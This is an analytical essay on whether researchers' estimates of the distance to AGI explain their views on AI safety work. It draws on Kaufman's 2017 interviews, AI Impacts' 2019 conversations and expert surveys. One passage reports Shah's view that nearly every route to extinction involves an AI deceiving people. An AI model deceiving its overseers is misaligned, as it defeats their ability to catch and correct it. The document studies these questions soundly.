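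He also dropped the question of whether researchers would take the risk seriously as AGI approached. He wrote that those who already thought AGI was close generally did take it seriously, and that many of them worked on it. If he was right, researchers who believe AGI is near are more likely to be interested in safety work. But he had no counts for this claim or for the size of each camp, and some of these people may have become interested in safety before they came to think AGI was close.

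The hypothesis followed the next day, in *Technical Distance to AGI*. Kaufman guessed that the largest part of the disagreement over how to prioritize AI risk might turn out to be about how likely it was that AGI would come soon and look a lot like existing systems. He wrote down two statements that he expected most of the people he had talked to would accept:

- If current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within 10 years, the kind of questions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be very important for safety.
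- If the chance were below 1%, the questions would still be interesting and look useful for today's systems, but they would not be altruistically important.

Kaufman didn't say what should happen between 1% and 10%. His probability also combines how soon AGI arrives with how similar it is to current systems, so a researcher who expects AGI soon from an undiscovered method would give a very low figure, and so would one who expects prosaic AGI in forty years. The thresholds group both with the sceptics, although they disagree about when AGI will arrive and what methods will produce it.

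For the hypothesis to be right, people on both sides have to accept the two statements but give different probabilities, which would make distance a crux for them. The hypothesis would fail if the two sides gave similar probabilities, or if many people on either side rejected one of the statements. Littman had already hinted at such a rejection when he doubted that he would find loss of control urgent even if present techniques were enough.

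Kaufman admitted that he hadn't shown the statements to any of the people he interviewed. He planned to write to all of them to ask whether the statements captured their views, what probability they gave and why. That would have been a much better test than the conversation with Littman, because nobody would have had to imagine being certain of something they thought impossible. It would also have separated the two ways the hypothesis could fail. He thought existing surveys were no substitute because they covered timing, not similarity to present systems, and he suspected that respondents answered off the cuff. His later posts don't report any replies or any researcher's estimate of the probability.

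### How much transfer changes the answer

The two thresholds leave out a group Kaufman had described a day earlier: researchers who thought AGI was further off but expected lessons from current systems to carry over. Such a researcher could put the chance of AGI arriving soon and resembling current systems below 1% and still value safety work highly.

A simple model, invented here for illustration and not Kaufman's own, indicates how much this omission matters. Let *p* be the chance that current systems lead to AGI within 10 years. Let *t*(near) be the chance that a piece of today's safety work proves useful if that happens, and *t*(far) the chance that it proves useful if AGI comes later or by another route. The overall chance that the work proves useful is then

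value = *p* × *t*(near) + (1 − *p*) × *t*(far).

Suppose everyone agrees that *t*(near) is 0.5. The table gives the value of the work at Kaufman's two thresholds for three opinions about *t*(far).

| Chance of transfer if AGI is far, *t*(far) | Value if *p* is 10% | Value if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.302 |

If today's work is useless for a distant AGI, it is worth ten times as much to someone at the upper threshold as to someone at the lower one. Kaufman's two statements make the most sense on that assumption. If the work has a 2% chance of transferring to a distant AGI, the ratio falls to less than three. With a 30% chance, the two values are nearly equal, because most of the value comes from the cases in which AGI is far away.

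A researcher's belief about transfer then matters more than his belief about distance. A researcher who puts *p* at 1% and *t*(far) at 0.3 values the work more than four times as highly as one who puts *p* at 10% and *t*(far) at 0.02 (0.302 against 0.068). The second researcher would have to raise his *p* to about 59% to value the work as highly as the first without changing his mind about transfer.

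The model treats useful work as equally valuable whether AGI is near or far. Amodei would have disputed this, since he thought the risk was much higher if AGI came quickly. If useful work counts for five times as much when AGI is near, then with *t*(far) at 0.02 the values become 0.268 and 0.045, a sixfold difference. With *t*(far) at 0.3 they become 0.520 and 0.322, so distance matters again, but the value for the researcher at the lower threshold is still about 62% of her colleague's.

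A defender of Kaufman's hypothesis could reply that *t*(far) partly measures distance. A researcher might expect her work to transfer because she thinks AGI will resemble present systems, even if it is forty years away. She would then believe that the technical distance is small, and would look like a sceptic only because of the 10-year limit. But she might instead expect transfer because she thinks a problem such as side effects will arise in any capable system, however it works. That belief isn't about distance, and it is closer to the one that Amodei and colleagues expressed in their paper. To distinguish these reasons, Kaufman would have had to ask researchers why they expected transfer as well as whether they did.

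Three days after the hypothesis appeared, Kaufman published *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017). Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, thought AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that people couldn't productively work on it yet. Before the conversation he had looked at *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the paper on learning from comparisons of video clips. He thought both were good machine learning but very unlikely to make AGI safer, because the systems that eventually become AGI would look very different from present ones.

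One of his reasons concerned *utility functions*, which score outcomes by how much somebody prefers them. Wiedenbeck thought much of the research on learning from people relied on systems learning such functions. He said economists use them because they make the mathematics manageable, but that they describe real human behaviour badly. He accepted that fitting utility functions to people's choices probably solved some problems well, but thought it very unlikely to lead to AGI. If something like deep learning remained part of AGI, he expected it to handle specific problems and not to be a critical component.

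Wiedenbeck fits Kaufman's hypothesis better than Littman does, because he granted that the problem could be serious and objected only that today's work would not transfer. He and Kaufman tried to go further into why AGI would look so different, but made no progress. Wiedenbeck believed there were deep questions about intelligence that nobody understood yet, and that answering them would produce very different systems. Kaufman added that he kept encountering very different intuitions about how much technical work remained and whether today's work would transfer. He was now listing transfer alongside distance. The day before he announced the hypothesis, he had treated transfer as a consequence of how similar AGI would be to present systems.

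### What Kaufman retracted

Kaufman withdrew the hypothesis on 18 July. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* he wrote that he had "hypothesized (incorrectly)" that distance, which he described as some combination of time and technology, was the main difference between researchers who thought they could work on AI risk now and those who thought they couldn't. This version of the hypothesis was broader than the one of 11 July. It had no thresholds, and it was about whether people could work on the risk rather than how to prioritize it.

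He did not explain what had changed his mind. He recommended comments on the original post by "Jacob, Paul, Dario", but the accessible copies of the post do not include those comments. The three commenters were probably Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, since Kaufman's acknowledgements in September include one person with each first name. All three co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so if these were the commenters, the comments he recommended came from people who favoured AI safety work.

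Kaufman retracted only his claim that distance to AGI was the *main* difference between sceptics and supporters, so distance could still be one of several important differences. He did not write that the two groups expected AGI at the same time, or that distance failed to predict their views. He also did not say whether the problem was the probabilities people gave or the two statements he had expected them to accept.

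Kaufman's published interviews could not have settled whether the hypothesis was true. By 18 July he had written up three, one with Amodei, who favoured safety work, and two with researchers who thought AGI was too distant for it. The two sceptics fit the hypothesis, but without Amodei's estimate of the distance to AGI, his view can't be compared with theirs. Kaufman had spoken to three more researchers that week, but he did not report in the update how distant they thought AGI was.

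Kaufman also sought out people from each camp, so the mixture of views he heard cannot show how common each one was. In the conclusion of the *Superintelligence Risk Project* he thanked fifteen people by name and several others who had spoken to him anonymously, but he didn't count how many held each view. He let interviewees choose between publication under their own name, anonymous publication and no publication. They could change their minds even after he had drafted his notes, and one did after a long exchange over the wording. This was fair to the interviewees, but it means that readers see only some of his conversations with a group he had already selected. Kaufman had a better basis for his judgement because he heard the unpublished conversations too. Readers can't check his retraction, but they can give it some weight as the opinion of a careful interviewer who changed his mind within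 a week.

### Objections that did not depend on distance

Other posts record reasons for doubting safety work that might remain even if researchers agreed about AGI. The most developed came from an anonymous researcher at one of the main industry labs, a friend Kaufman knew from outside effective altruism. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (Kaufman, 2017), the friend argued that hardware and data almost entirely determined the pace of machine learning. The friend thought that if researchers in the mid-1950s had had the hardware and data of 2017, they would have reached roughly the field's 2017 state within ten to twenty years. The friend pointed out that people knew how to train neural networks with many layers decades before computers were fast enough to make them useful.

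The friend gave the same explanation for the sudden success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts had thought mastering Go was ten years away, and the friend believed it would have taken nearly that long on academic budgets. It took a couple of years because a company saw promising early results and put far more engineers and hardware on the project than anyone had before.

The friend concluded that nobody should try to influence the field's direction more than a few years ahead, because faster hardware would soon make a neglected area's unsolved problems easy and the area would catch up. This is an objection to *differential technology development*, the strategy of speeding up the parts of AI that make it safer relative to the rest, as in Amodei's plan to bring research on goals level with research on prediction. Littman had objected that people lacked the ideas for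 AGI, whereas Kaufman's friend thought a lack of ideas seldom held the field back. Still, both gave reasons to doubt that safety work done now would make much difference later.

Kaufman suspected that his friend and Amodei disagreed about what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. A neglected area will soon get attention if the fraction is high, but good directions can go unexplored for years if it is low, as Amodei's remark about the shortage of researchers implies. Kaufman also connected this disagreement to the distance to AGI. Suppose a neglected area takes six years to catch up. Extra work on it today would leave it further along if AGI came in three years, but would make no difference if AGI came in thirty. A researcher who expects neglected areas to catch up therefore has more reason to care about distance.

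Sceptics also commonly wanted an example of the catastrophe Kaufman was asking them about. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (Kaufman, 2017), he collected five and found none of them convincing. One, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, imagines algorithms whose goal is to reduce the incidence of cancer. They design a drug that prevents cancer but, years after everyone has started taking it, releases a toxin that kills its users before they can develop the disease. Kaufman thought that such stories lead readers to ask why nobody would "just" do something obvious to stop the disaster, and that critics then become much less willing to engage. He wrote that it is very easy to give an example of what could happen with other threats to humanity. Even a researcher who expects AGI within five years could object that there is no convincing example, because the objection is about whether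 AGI would be dangerous.

Some researchers had no considered view of AI safety to explain. According to Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), many of those he talked to didn't know that anyone was trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence. Others had heard of it mainly through Bostrom, MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. One researcher had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything associated with him, including effective altruism, and cited a recruitment page Yudkowsky had written in 2003 as the work of a crank. Kaufman had at first taken the page for a parody. Yudkowsky told Kaufman that he now saw the page more as a scientist sees an outdated paper than as something to retract.

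Hostility toward Yudkowsky's circle could easily produce a correlation between researchers' estimates of the distance to AGI and their views on safety work, without either causing the other. A researcher who dismisses the circle may dismiss both its talk of AGI and its research. But Kaufman reported strong hostility of this kind in only one person, and he didn't report that person's estimate of the distance to AGI.

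### The September conclusion

Kaufman spent most of July on the project but did not write his conclusion until 15 September. He wasn't convinced either way about whether people should give AI risk a high priority. Well-qualified researchers had "massively different views" on how capable machine-learning systems were, how capable they would soon be, and how anyone could influence their development. He thought people could make progress on these questions, but only with a much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had.

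Two months after rejecting the hypothesis, Kaufman still thought the case for making current systems safer depended on how far away human-level AI is. If few breakthroughs or hardware improvements remained, he wrote, the work was directly relevant, and it was very important to understand current systems and get them to do what people want. If many remained, he found the case more complicated and somewhat weaker. His retraction is therefore hard to read as a claim that distance doesn't matter. He may have decided that distance was useful for sorting the arguments but didn't accurately describe what divided the researchers he met.

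Kaufman considered several arguments for working on AI safety even if AGI was far away. One was that early results can open up later research. But better hardware and other discoveries will make the same research easier, and researchers who wait run less risk of solving a problem that turns out not to matter. After talking to researchers, he leaned towards thinking that these considerations favoured waiting. He also thought there might be little warning before clearly weak systems gave way to extremely capable ones, which would justify always having some people working on safety.

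The argument he valued most was about building a field. If safety became urgent, it would help to already have trained researchers, good working habits and an accepted academic career path. Preparing early would divert a lot of effort if the work had no other use, but making current systems safer is generally good machine learning as well. He also feared that researchers might come to see safety as something only cranks did. In July he had read Open Philanthropy's notes on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. He concluded that heavy publicity before any scientific success had turned scientists in neighbouring fields against both subjects, which lost people who could have done the technical work.

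Kaufman's own opinion does not fit the hypothesis neatly. He thought AGI was still pretty far away, in both time and technical work, but he still thought it useful for some people to work on AI safety. He gave no probability, so it is unclear whether his estimate was below his own 1% threshold. He thought most of the value of working on safety now came from building the field, and that the research itself would be somewhat more efficient later, much as Ord had argued in 2014. He therefore favoured growing the field slowly and steadily with the people best suited to the work, though he found it hard to say how many there should be.

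## Interviews of 2019 with optimists about AI safety

Kaufman never published an estimate of the distance to AGI from anyone who favoured safety work, so readers couldn't compare the two sides. Two years later, AI Impacts collected some estimates from a narrower group. In August and September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, sometimes joined by Ronny Fernandez and Sara Haxhia, interviewed five people about why they were relatively optimistic about advanced AI.

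AI Impacts chose the speakers for their opinions. Long (2019) wrote that the project aimed to document arguments for optimism. He said he approached Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, because Davis knew AI and had written a critical review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) described Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, as relatively hopeful. Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave were doctoral students and safety researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had begun debating AI risk with Yudkowsky more than a decade earlier.

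The interviewers asked whether it was valuable for people to spend significant effort on reducing the risk from advanced AI. They usually also asked how likely serious harm was without extra safety work, and what evidence would change the interviewee's mind. They had no standard question about the distance to AGI. Long asked Davis and Hanson for their timelines, but nobody asked Christiano for a date. Shah brought up his own timeline, and the interviewers then asked what he meant by "current techniques" and how likely he thought those techniques were to lead to AGI.

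### Davis's other objections

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within 50 years. He said that nobody knew how to give computers common sense or represent the meaning of language, and that deep learning was unlikely to solve these problems. He thought the field needed "a major turnaround" and then decades more work. Kaufman's sceptics had said much the same. Davis also gave safety work a very low priority, well below cybercrime and insecure internet-connected devices.

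But he had other objections, which would hold even if AGI were near. He denied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do whatever it wanted. Neolithic villagers, he said, could still kill a genius who turned up from 2019. He thought engineers could fairly easily build an AI that people can turn off, unless they put it in charge of something like a power grid or deliberately made it dangerous. He also thought any AI about as intelligent as a person would need common sense, and would therefore see no point in committing mass murder to fetch the milk.

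Davis put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within 200 years at less than 1 in 100. This combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it causes trouble if it does. If he gave human-level AI only a one-in-four chance of arriving in that time, he would still have to think it had less than a 4% chance of becoming a major problem once it arrived. So his optimism about autonomous AI probably came more from what he thought AGI would be like than from how far away he thought it was. But he thought there was a fairly large chance that people would misuse AI and cause serious harm, and he wanted more effort on law and regulation.

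### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that people should normally wait until a problem takes a substantial form before working on it, because they will know more by then and will have more resources if they save them now. In his view, anyone who wants to start early has to show that the problem is an exception.

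Ord had also favoured leaving much of the direct research until later, but he wanted people to build the field early. Hanson thought it was too soon even to build the field. He asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 building a field to study nuclear war. He thought the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that being off by a factor of ten would be "crazy".

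Hanson's argument about concrete designs is closer to Ng's and Littman's complaint that nobody could work on the problem productively. He accepted that engineers often prevent accidents that have never happened. Designers of a nuclear plant can ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, but only because they have plans to examine. Hanson thought people could do very little of this with an abstract description of a system. He wanted people to work on problems they could already see, such as hacking and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings), and to deal with later problems when the systems that caused them existed.

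The exception Hanson took most seriously was AI that arrives suddenly. He called progress *lumpy* if it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Two people can both expect AGI in 200 years on average but disagree about lumpiness. If AGI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% each year, or 9.5% over the next 20 years. If it depends on thousands of small advances, Hanson said, it might take 10% more or less time than expected. That range is 180 to 220 years, with almost no chance of AGI in the next 20. Someone who expects one discovery has some reason to prepare now, and someone who expects many small advances has very little, although both would give the same average date in a survey.

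Hanson expected progress to be gradual because most innovation in other fields has consisted of many small improvements. He cited the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 and the spread of citations across academic papers. This is reasonable evidence if AI is like other technologies, but it is weaker against someone who expects AI to be different because they think intelligence depends on a few simple principles that nobody has found yet. Hanson said he would change his mind if someone showed him large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance.

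He still thought a few people should always be asking whether the time had come to start, and that 10 to 100 people thinking abstractly about future problems were probably enough. He also suggested a system for tracking progress, so that people would know when to start. His larger complaint was that people who think about the future gave AI risk too much of their attention. When Bergal asked how likely serious harm was without extra safety work, he gave no number. Instead, he said that space colonization enthusiasts had announced for 50 years that its time had come, and he worried that early warnings about AI would make people ignore later ones.

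Bergal then described the opposing case, that if AGI may come within about 20 years from something like current techniques, researchers already have systems to study and can work on interpreting them or training them against difficult examples. Hanson answered that "the whole issue" was how plausible it was that these techniques would produce broad human-level AI within 20 years. If they would, he had no objection to Christiano's strategies. His answer is very close to the first of the two statements that Kaufman had expected both sides to accept.

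### Solving problems as they appear

Christiano told AI Impacts that many machine-learning researchers expect to try a lot of things, run into some problems and probably solve them. He thought that whether they are right was probably the most important question dividing optimists from pessimists. Researchers can hold this view however far away they think AGI is. Even if AGI were ten years away, a researcher who held it might do no special safety work, because she expects ordinary development to fix the problems that arise.

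Shah gave the most detailed argument for optimism, although he thought AGI might be fairly near. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he very tentatively gave a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, and a 30–40% chance of reaching it in that time with roughly current techniques. He still thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the safety field vanished. He assumed that the field's existing results would remain, as would the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI. In comments on Bergal's post about the interview, he said that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

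His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically. He thought nearly every route to extinction involved an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI doing this earlier, when less was at stake. He expected researchers to then investigate and fix the cause. He pointed out that when people noticed that AI systems were unfair, a great deal of research on fairness followed.

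The fairness example supports only part of the argument. It shows that researchers respond to a visible problem, but companies kept using the unfair systems in the meantime. Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. But if an AI could cause a catastrophe, developers would have to fix it before using it. Bergal also suggested that competition might push developers to release more powerful systems despite failures. Shah replied that developers had strong reasons to be careful, because extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else, but this assumes that they would recognize the danger.

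Shah would have been far more pessimistic if he had expected AI to go from below human level to far above it within a week. In that case he put the chance of "doom" at 70% or more, though he had little confidence in the figure. He stressed that "slow" progress meant gradual progress and did not have to take many years. For him, safety therefore depended much more on how AGI arrives than on when, as Alexander had suggested in 2015.

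Bergal reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that the interviewees complained, without prompting, that people with different views of AI risk did not engage with one another enough. Many of the optimists said they did not understand MIRI's views well. This makes their confidence that ordinary research would be enough less persuasive, because MIRI had the most developed arguments against it.

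### Why optimists worked on safety anyway

Christiano expected the future to be about 10% worse on average because of failures to make AI do what people want. This figure is an expected loss of value, not a probability of extinction, so a one-in-ten chance of losing everything and a one-in-five chance of losing half would each count as 10%. He called the number made up, and two years later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it might be 10% or 20%.

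Christiano thought that losing 10% of the future's value was bad enough to justify the work, and he supported this with a rough calculation. If a serious research effort could halve the loss, it would save 5% of the future's value. So few people were working on the problem that he thought one more could easily contribute a thousandth of that saving, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value. A person can therefore expect things to go well and still think that safety research is an excellent use of time. The calculation does not include a date for AGI, but the date could affect the result, since Christiano thought the loss would probably exceed 10% if AI came soon, and the loss might be harder to reduce if AGI were very distant.

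To test the second possibility, Bergal asked Paul Christiano what he would think of his own research if AGI did not come from present techniques. He was working on *iterated amplification*, a plan to use AI systems to help people train slightly more capable ones, and then repeat the process. He doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like his, but expected it to share many subproblems. Even expert systems, which follow rules that people write down, seemed to him to need much of the same reasoning. In terms of the transfer model above, he gave his work a fair chance of being useful even if AGI was technically distant. This was only his impression, and he had no example of a safety method that had stayed useful after such a change.

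Christiano was also hopeful because clearly stated problems about algorithms are usually either solved within about ten years or shown to be impossible. Shah agreed about such problems but did not think AI risk was one of them, because nobody could state it without vague ideas such as "trying to do something". He thought it might therefore take longer to solve, which would be a reason to start working on it earlier, however far away AGI is.

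Gleave's reasons had more to do with the state of the field. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said AI researchers were paying too little attention to building safe and reliable systems. He thought several unsolved problems could appear with little warning, which is a reason not to wait for them. He also thought a few more people could have a large effect if they got other researchers to take the problems seriously.

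### Comparing the five

The table gives each speaker's view in 2019 unless otherwise noted. Gleave's estimate of the distance to AGI comes from *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Speaker | Distance to AGI | Expected risk | Safety work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Probably more than 50 years; needs a major change of direction | Under 1% that autonomous AI is a major problem within 200 years | Very low priority; current approaches misdirected |
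| Hanson | At least a century, perhaps several | Not stated | Too early, apart from 10 to 100 people |
| Christiano | No date stated; learning methods like today's reasonably likely to play a part | Future about 10% worse on average | Valuable, neglected and tractable |
| Shah | 50% within 20 years; 30–40% by roughly current techniques in that time | About 10% chance of extinction from AI working against people, without more safety work | No overall verdict stated; did safety research himself |
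| Gleave | In 2025: fully autonomous AI that outcompetes people perhaps not until about 2040 | About 10% that safety is as hard as MIRI thinks; this is not a probability of harm | Worth doing; a few more people could matter a lot |

Only three people in the table have usable dates from 2019, and their views fit Kaufman's original hypothesis. Davis and Hanson put AGI furthest away and thought most safety work was a mistake, while Shah thought AGI might be near and worked on safety. But AI Impacts had picked two critics from outside the field and one researcher from inside it. It had also looked for optimists, so it left out people who expected AGI soon and thought it would be a disaster. The table can therefore show that a combination of views existed, but not how common it was.

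Davis and Hanson both thought AGI was very distant, but they drew different conclusions. Hanson's advice was mainly about timing, and he accepted that Christiano's research would make sense if AGI were near. Davis thought the proposals from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell addressed the wrong problems, an objection that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If both men learned that AGI would arrive in 15 years, Hanson might well support Christiano's research, while Davis might well still ask for better engineering and regulation.

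Hanson thought AGI was at least a century away, which is at least 80 years later than the date by which Shah gave it a 50% chance of arriving. Yet both expected people to deal with most problems once they could see them. In a newsletter about four of the conversations, Shah listed three things the optimists had in common, none of which was an estimate of when AGI would arrive. They were unconvinced by the traditional arguments for risk and thought sudden jumps unlikely; they thought the safety problem would be easier to solve with more evidence; and they expected machine-learning researchers to try to solve it.

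The interviewers twice came close to asking whether distance to AGI was a crux. Long asked Davis whether his views on what human-level AI would require drove his other opinions. Davis said they certainly informed his opinions on both how urgent the problem was and what the real problems were likely to be. Haxhia asked Shah whether evidence for a longer timeline would change his research, and Shah said he would need more than two minutes to think about that. He had been trying to get AI researchers to think about how systems work with people, because for a while he couldn't see any useful research he could do on alignment itself. He now saw more that he could do on alignment, and expected to switch to it after finishing his doctorate.

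## Surveys of conference authors since 2016

Surveys of people who publish at machine-learning conferences give a better idea of how common each view is than a few selected interviews do. AI Impacts ran one in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Zhang and colleagues ran a similar one in 2019. Researchers' timelines shortened a great deal between 2022 and 2023. If distance to AGI explains much of the disagreement about safety research, support for that research should have grown as timelines shortened.

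### Samples and wording

The 2016 survey went to authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's top conferences. It had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Some of them had taken part in 2016, and the others had papers at the 2018 conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors from the 2021 conferences and got 738 replies (17%). In October 2023 it added four venues, offered each respondent $50, and got 2,778 replies (15%).

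The latest wave ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

Response rates this low leave a lot of room for bias. A commenter on the 2023 results, presented in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, which would make support for safety research look too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make timelines look too short.

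Grace and colleagues tried to limit both problems. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they compared 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. Most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers from industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Just 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts and activists did not dominate the sample. We still don't know what the 85% who didn't reply think about safety. AI Impacts believes its 2024 wave probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

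In the safety question, AI Impacts asks how much *society* should prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. AI Impacts defines this as any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimize risks rather than improve capabilities. Its examples include making algorithms easier for people to interpret, proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, studying long-term existential risks, and policy research. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, but it made no detectable difference to their answers.

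Nearly all the 2023 questions match those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition of safety after consulting safety researchers, and they warned that the new wording might explain some of the apparent growth in support since 2016. Their figure is a useful separate measurement but doesn't belong in the same series as the 2016, 2022 and 2023 results.

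### Dates for HLMI and support for safety research

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Want safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Not comparable (different milestone) | 68% (different definition) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 70% |

Support did not follow the dates. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year, while support rose by 19 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier, and support rose by only two points. (Zhang and colleagues give 47% rather than 49% for 2016, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

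The support figures are less precise than they look in the table, because only 167 people answered the safety question in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If these were random samples, the 95% margins would put the increase from 2016 to 2022 between 10 and 28 points, and the change from 2022 to 2023 between a fall of four points and a rise of eight. Support could therefore have risen modestly when timelines shortened. The change in timelines is better established. Among respondents who received the same version of the HLMI question in 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved about 12.5 years earlier, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.5 to 17.5 years.

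Other measures of the timeline fit the hypothesis no better. Respondents put HLMI about 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the larger drop in years remaining, which may matter more to researchers than the date, still came with the smaller rise in support. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI, which might matter more to someone worried mainly about AGI arriving unexpectedly soon, moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2025 to 2029, just when support was growing most. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this moved from the late 2130s to 2164 over the same six years.

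So the rise in support before 2022 probably did not come from a belief that AGI had come closer. The evidence from 2022 to 2023 is weaker than it looks, because respondents judged whether safety research should have *more priority than it has now*. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely publicized open letters on AI safety appeared, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher could have answered "more" both times yet wanted far more research in total in 2023, if she thought society had already doubled its attention to safety. The percentage also would not change if a researcher moved from "more" to "much more".

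Estimates of risk don't have this moving baseline, and they haven't consistently followed the HLMI dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved sharply earlier, but the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the December 2024 wave, the HLMI date moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Portfolio reports that the median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled in that wave from 5% to 10%.

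### What an average can hide

Each AI Impacts wave surveys a new set of authors. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve through each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The headline date, 2047, is the year when the averaged curve passes 50%.

An average of this kind can make a minority view look like a general one. Kaufman's upper threshold was a 10% chance that current systems would lead to AGI within ten years. The averaged curve of 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, nine years away, so on timing alone the average respondent was past that threshold a year before Kaufman proposed it. But the curve would also reach 10% if a fifth of the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within nine years and the rest gave it none, and then most of the field would be far below the threshold. In 2023, 56% of respondents believed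 that they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI by at least "a moderate amount".

The change from 68% to 70% also doesn't show whether researchers who think HLMI is near are more likely to want more safety research. Suppose 90% of those who think it is near want more, compared with 50% of those who think it is far. If 45% of researchers thought it was near in 2022 and 50% did in 2023, overall support would rise from 68% to 70%. The totals would be the same if the two groups didn't differ, with 68% of each wanting more research in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

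This doesn't conflict with the 13-year change in the average date, because a researcher who moves from 80 years to 50 lowers the average but still thinks HLMI is far away. But if 20 in every 100 researchers had moved from "far" to "near" and adopted the views of their new group, support would have risen by eight points, the most that the sampling error allows. A large gap between the groups and a large movement across it are therefore unlikely to have occurred together, unless the moving baseline hid the effect.

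The samples could also have been made up of different people. AI Impacts invites people who published in the year or so before the survey, and many who published in 2021 had not yet started in 2015. Support could have risen by 19 points because new researchers held different opinions, even if nobody changed their mind. Changes in membership explain the change in HLMI dates less well. The largest demographic difference in dates that Grace and colleagues reported was 11 years, between researchers who took their first degree in Asia and the rest. Even if the share with first degrees from Asia had risen by ten points in a year, the average date would have moved by only about one year. The four extra venues don't explain the change either, since authors from the old and new venues gave almost the same HLMI date.

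Testing whether people become more supportive of safety research as their timelines shorten requires surveying the same people twice. Part of Zhang and colleagues' sample had also been surveyed in 2016, but the definition of safety changed in between. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. In a survey that began in April 2026, the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Adding a question about safety research to a panel like this would test the link much better than comparing one year's authors with another's.

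### Important, hard, and no more valuable today

AI Impacts also asks about Russell's argument on badly chosen objectives, which bears more directly on loss of control than the broad question about safety research does. Respondents judge separately whether the problem is important, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today.

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem at least very important, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who thought it was much harder. As in 2022, respondents did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

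Part of this gap comes from the scales. Respondents rated the importance of the problem on its own, but they rated the value of working on it now against other problems in AI. A researcher who thinks her field has many very important problems can consistently call this one very important and say that work on it is "as valuable" as work on the others. Researchers also readily rate issues as important. When Zhang and colleagues listed 13 issues that governments and companies might need to manage over the next ten years, researchers rated nearly all of them about 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

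Distance to AGI could explain the rest of the gap, if respondents doubt, as Littman did, that today's work will transfer. The difficulty ratings suggest another explanation, that some respondents expect little progress from an hour spent on such a hard problem, however near AGI may be. AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they thought present work was or wasn't valuable, so the answers can't separate the two explanations.

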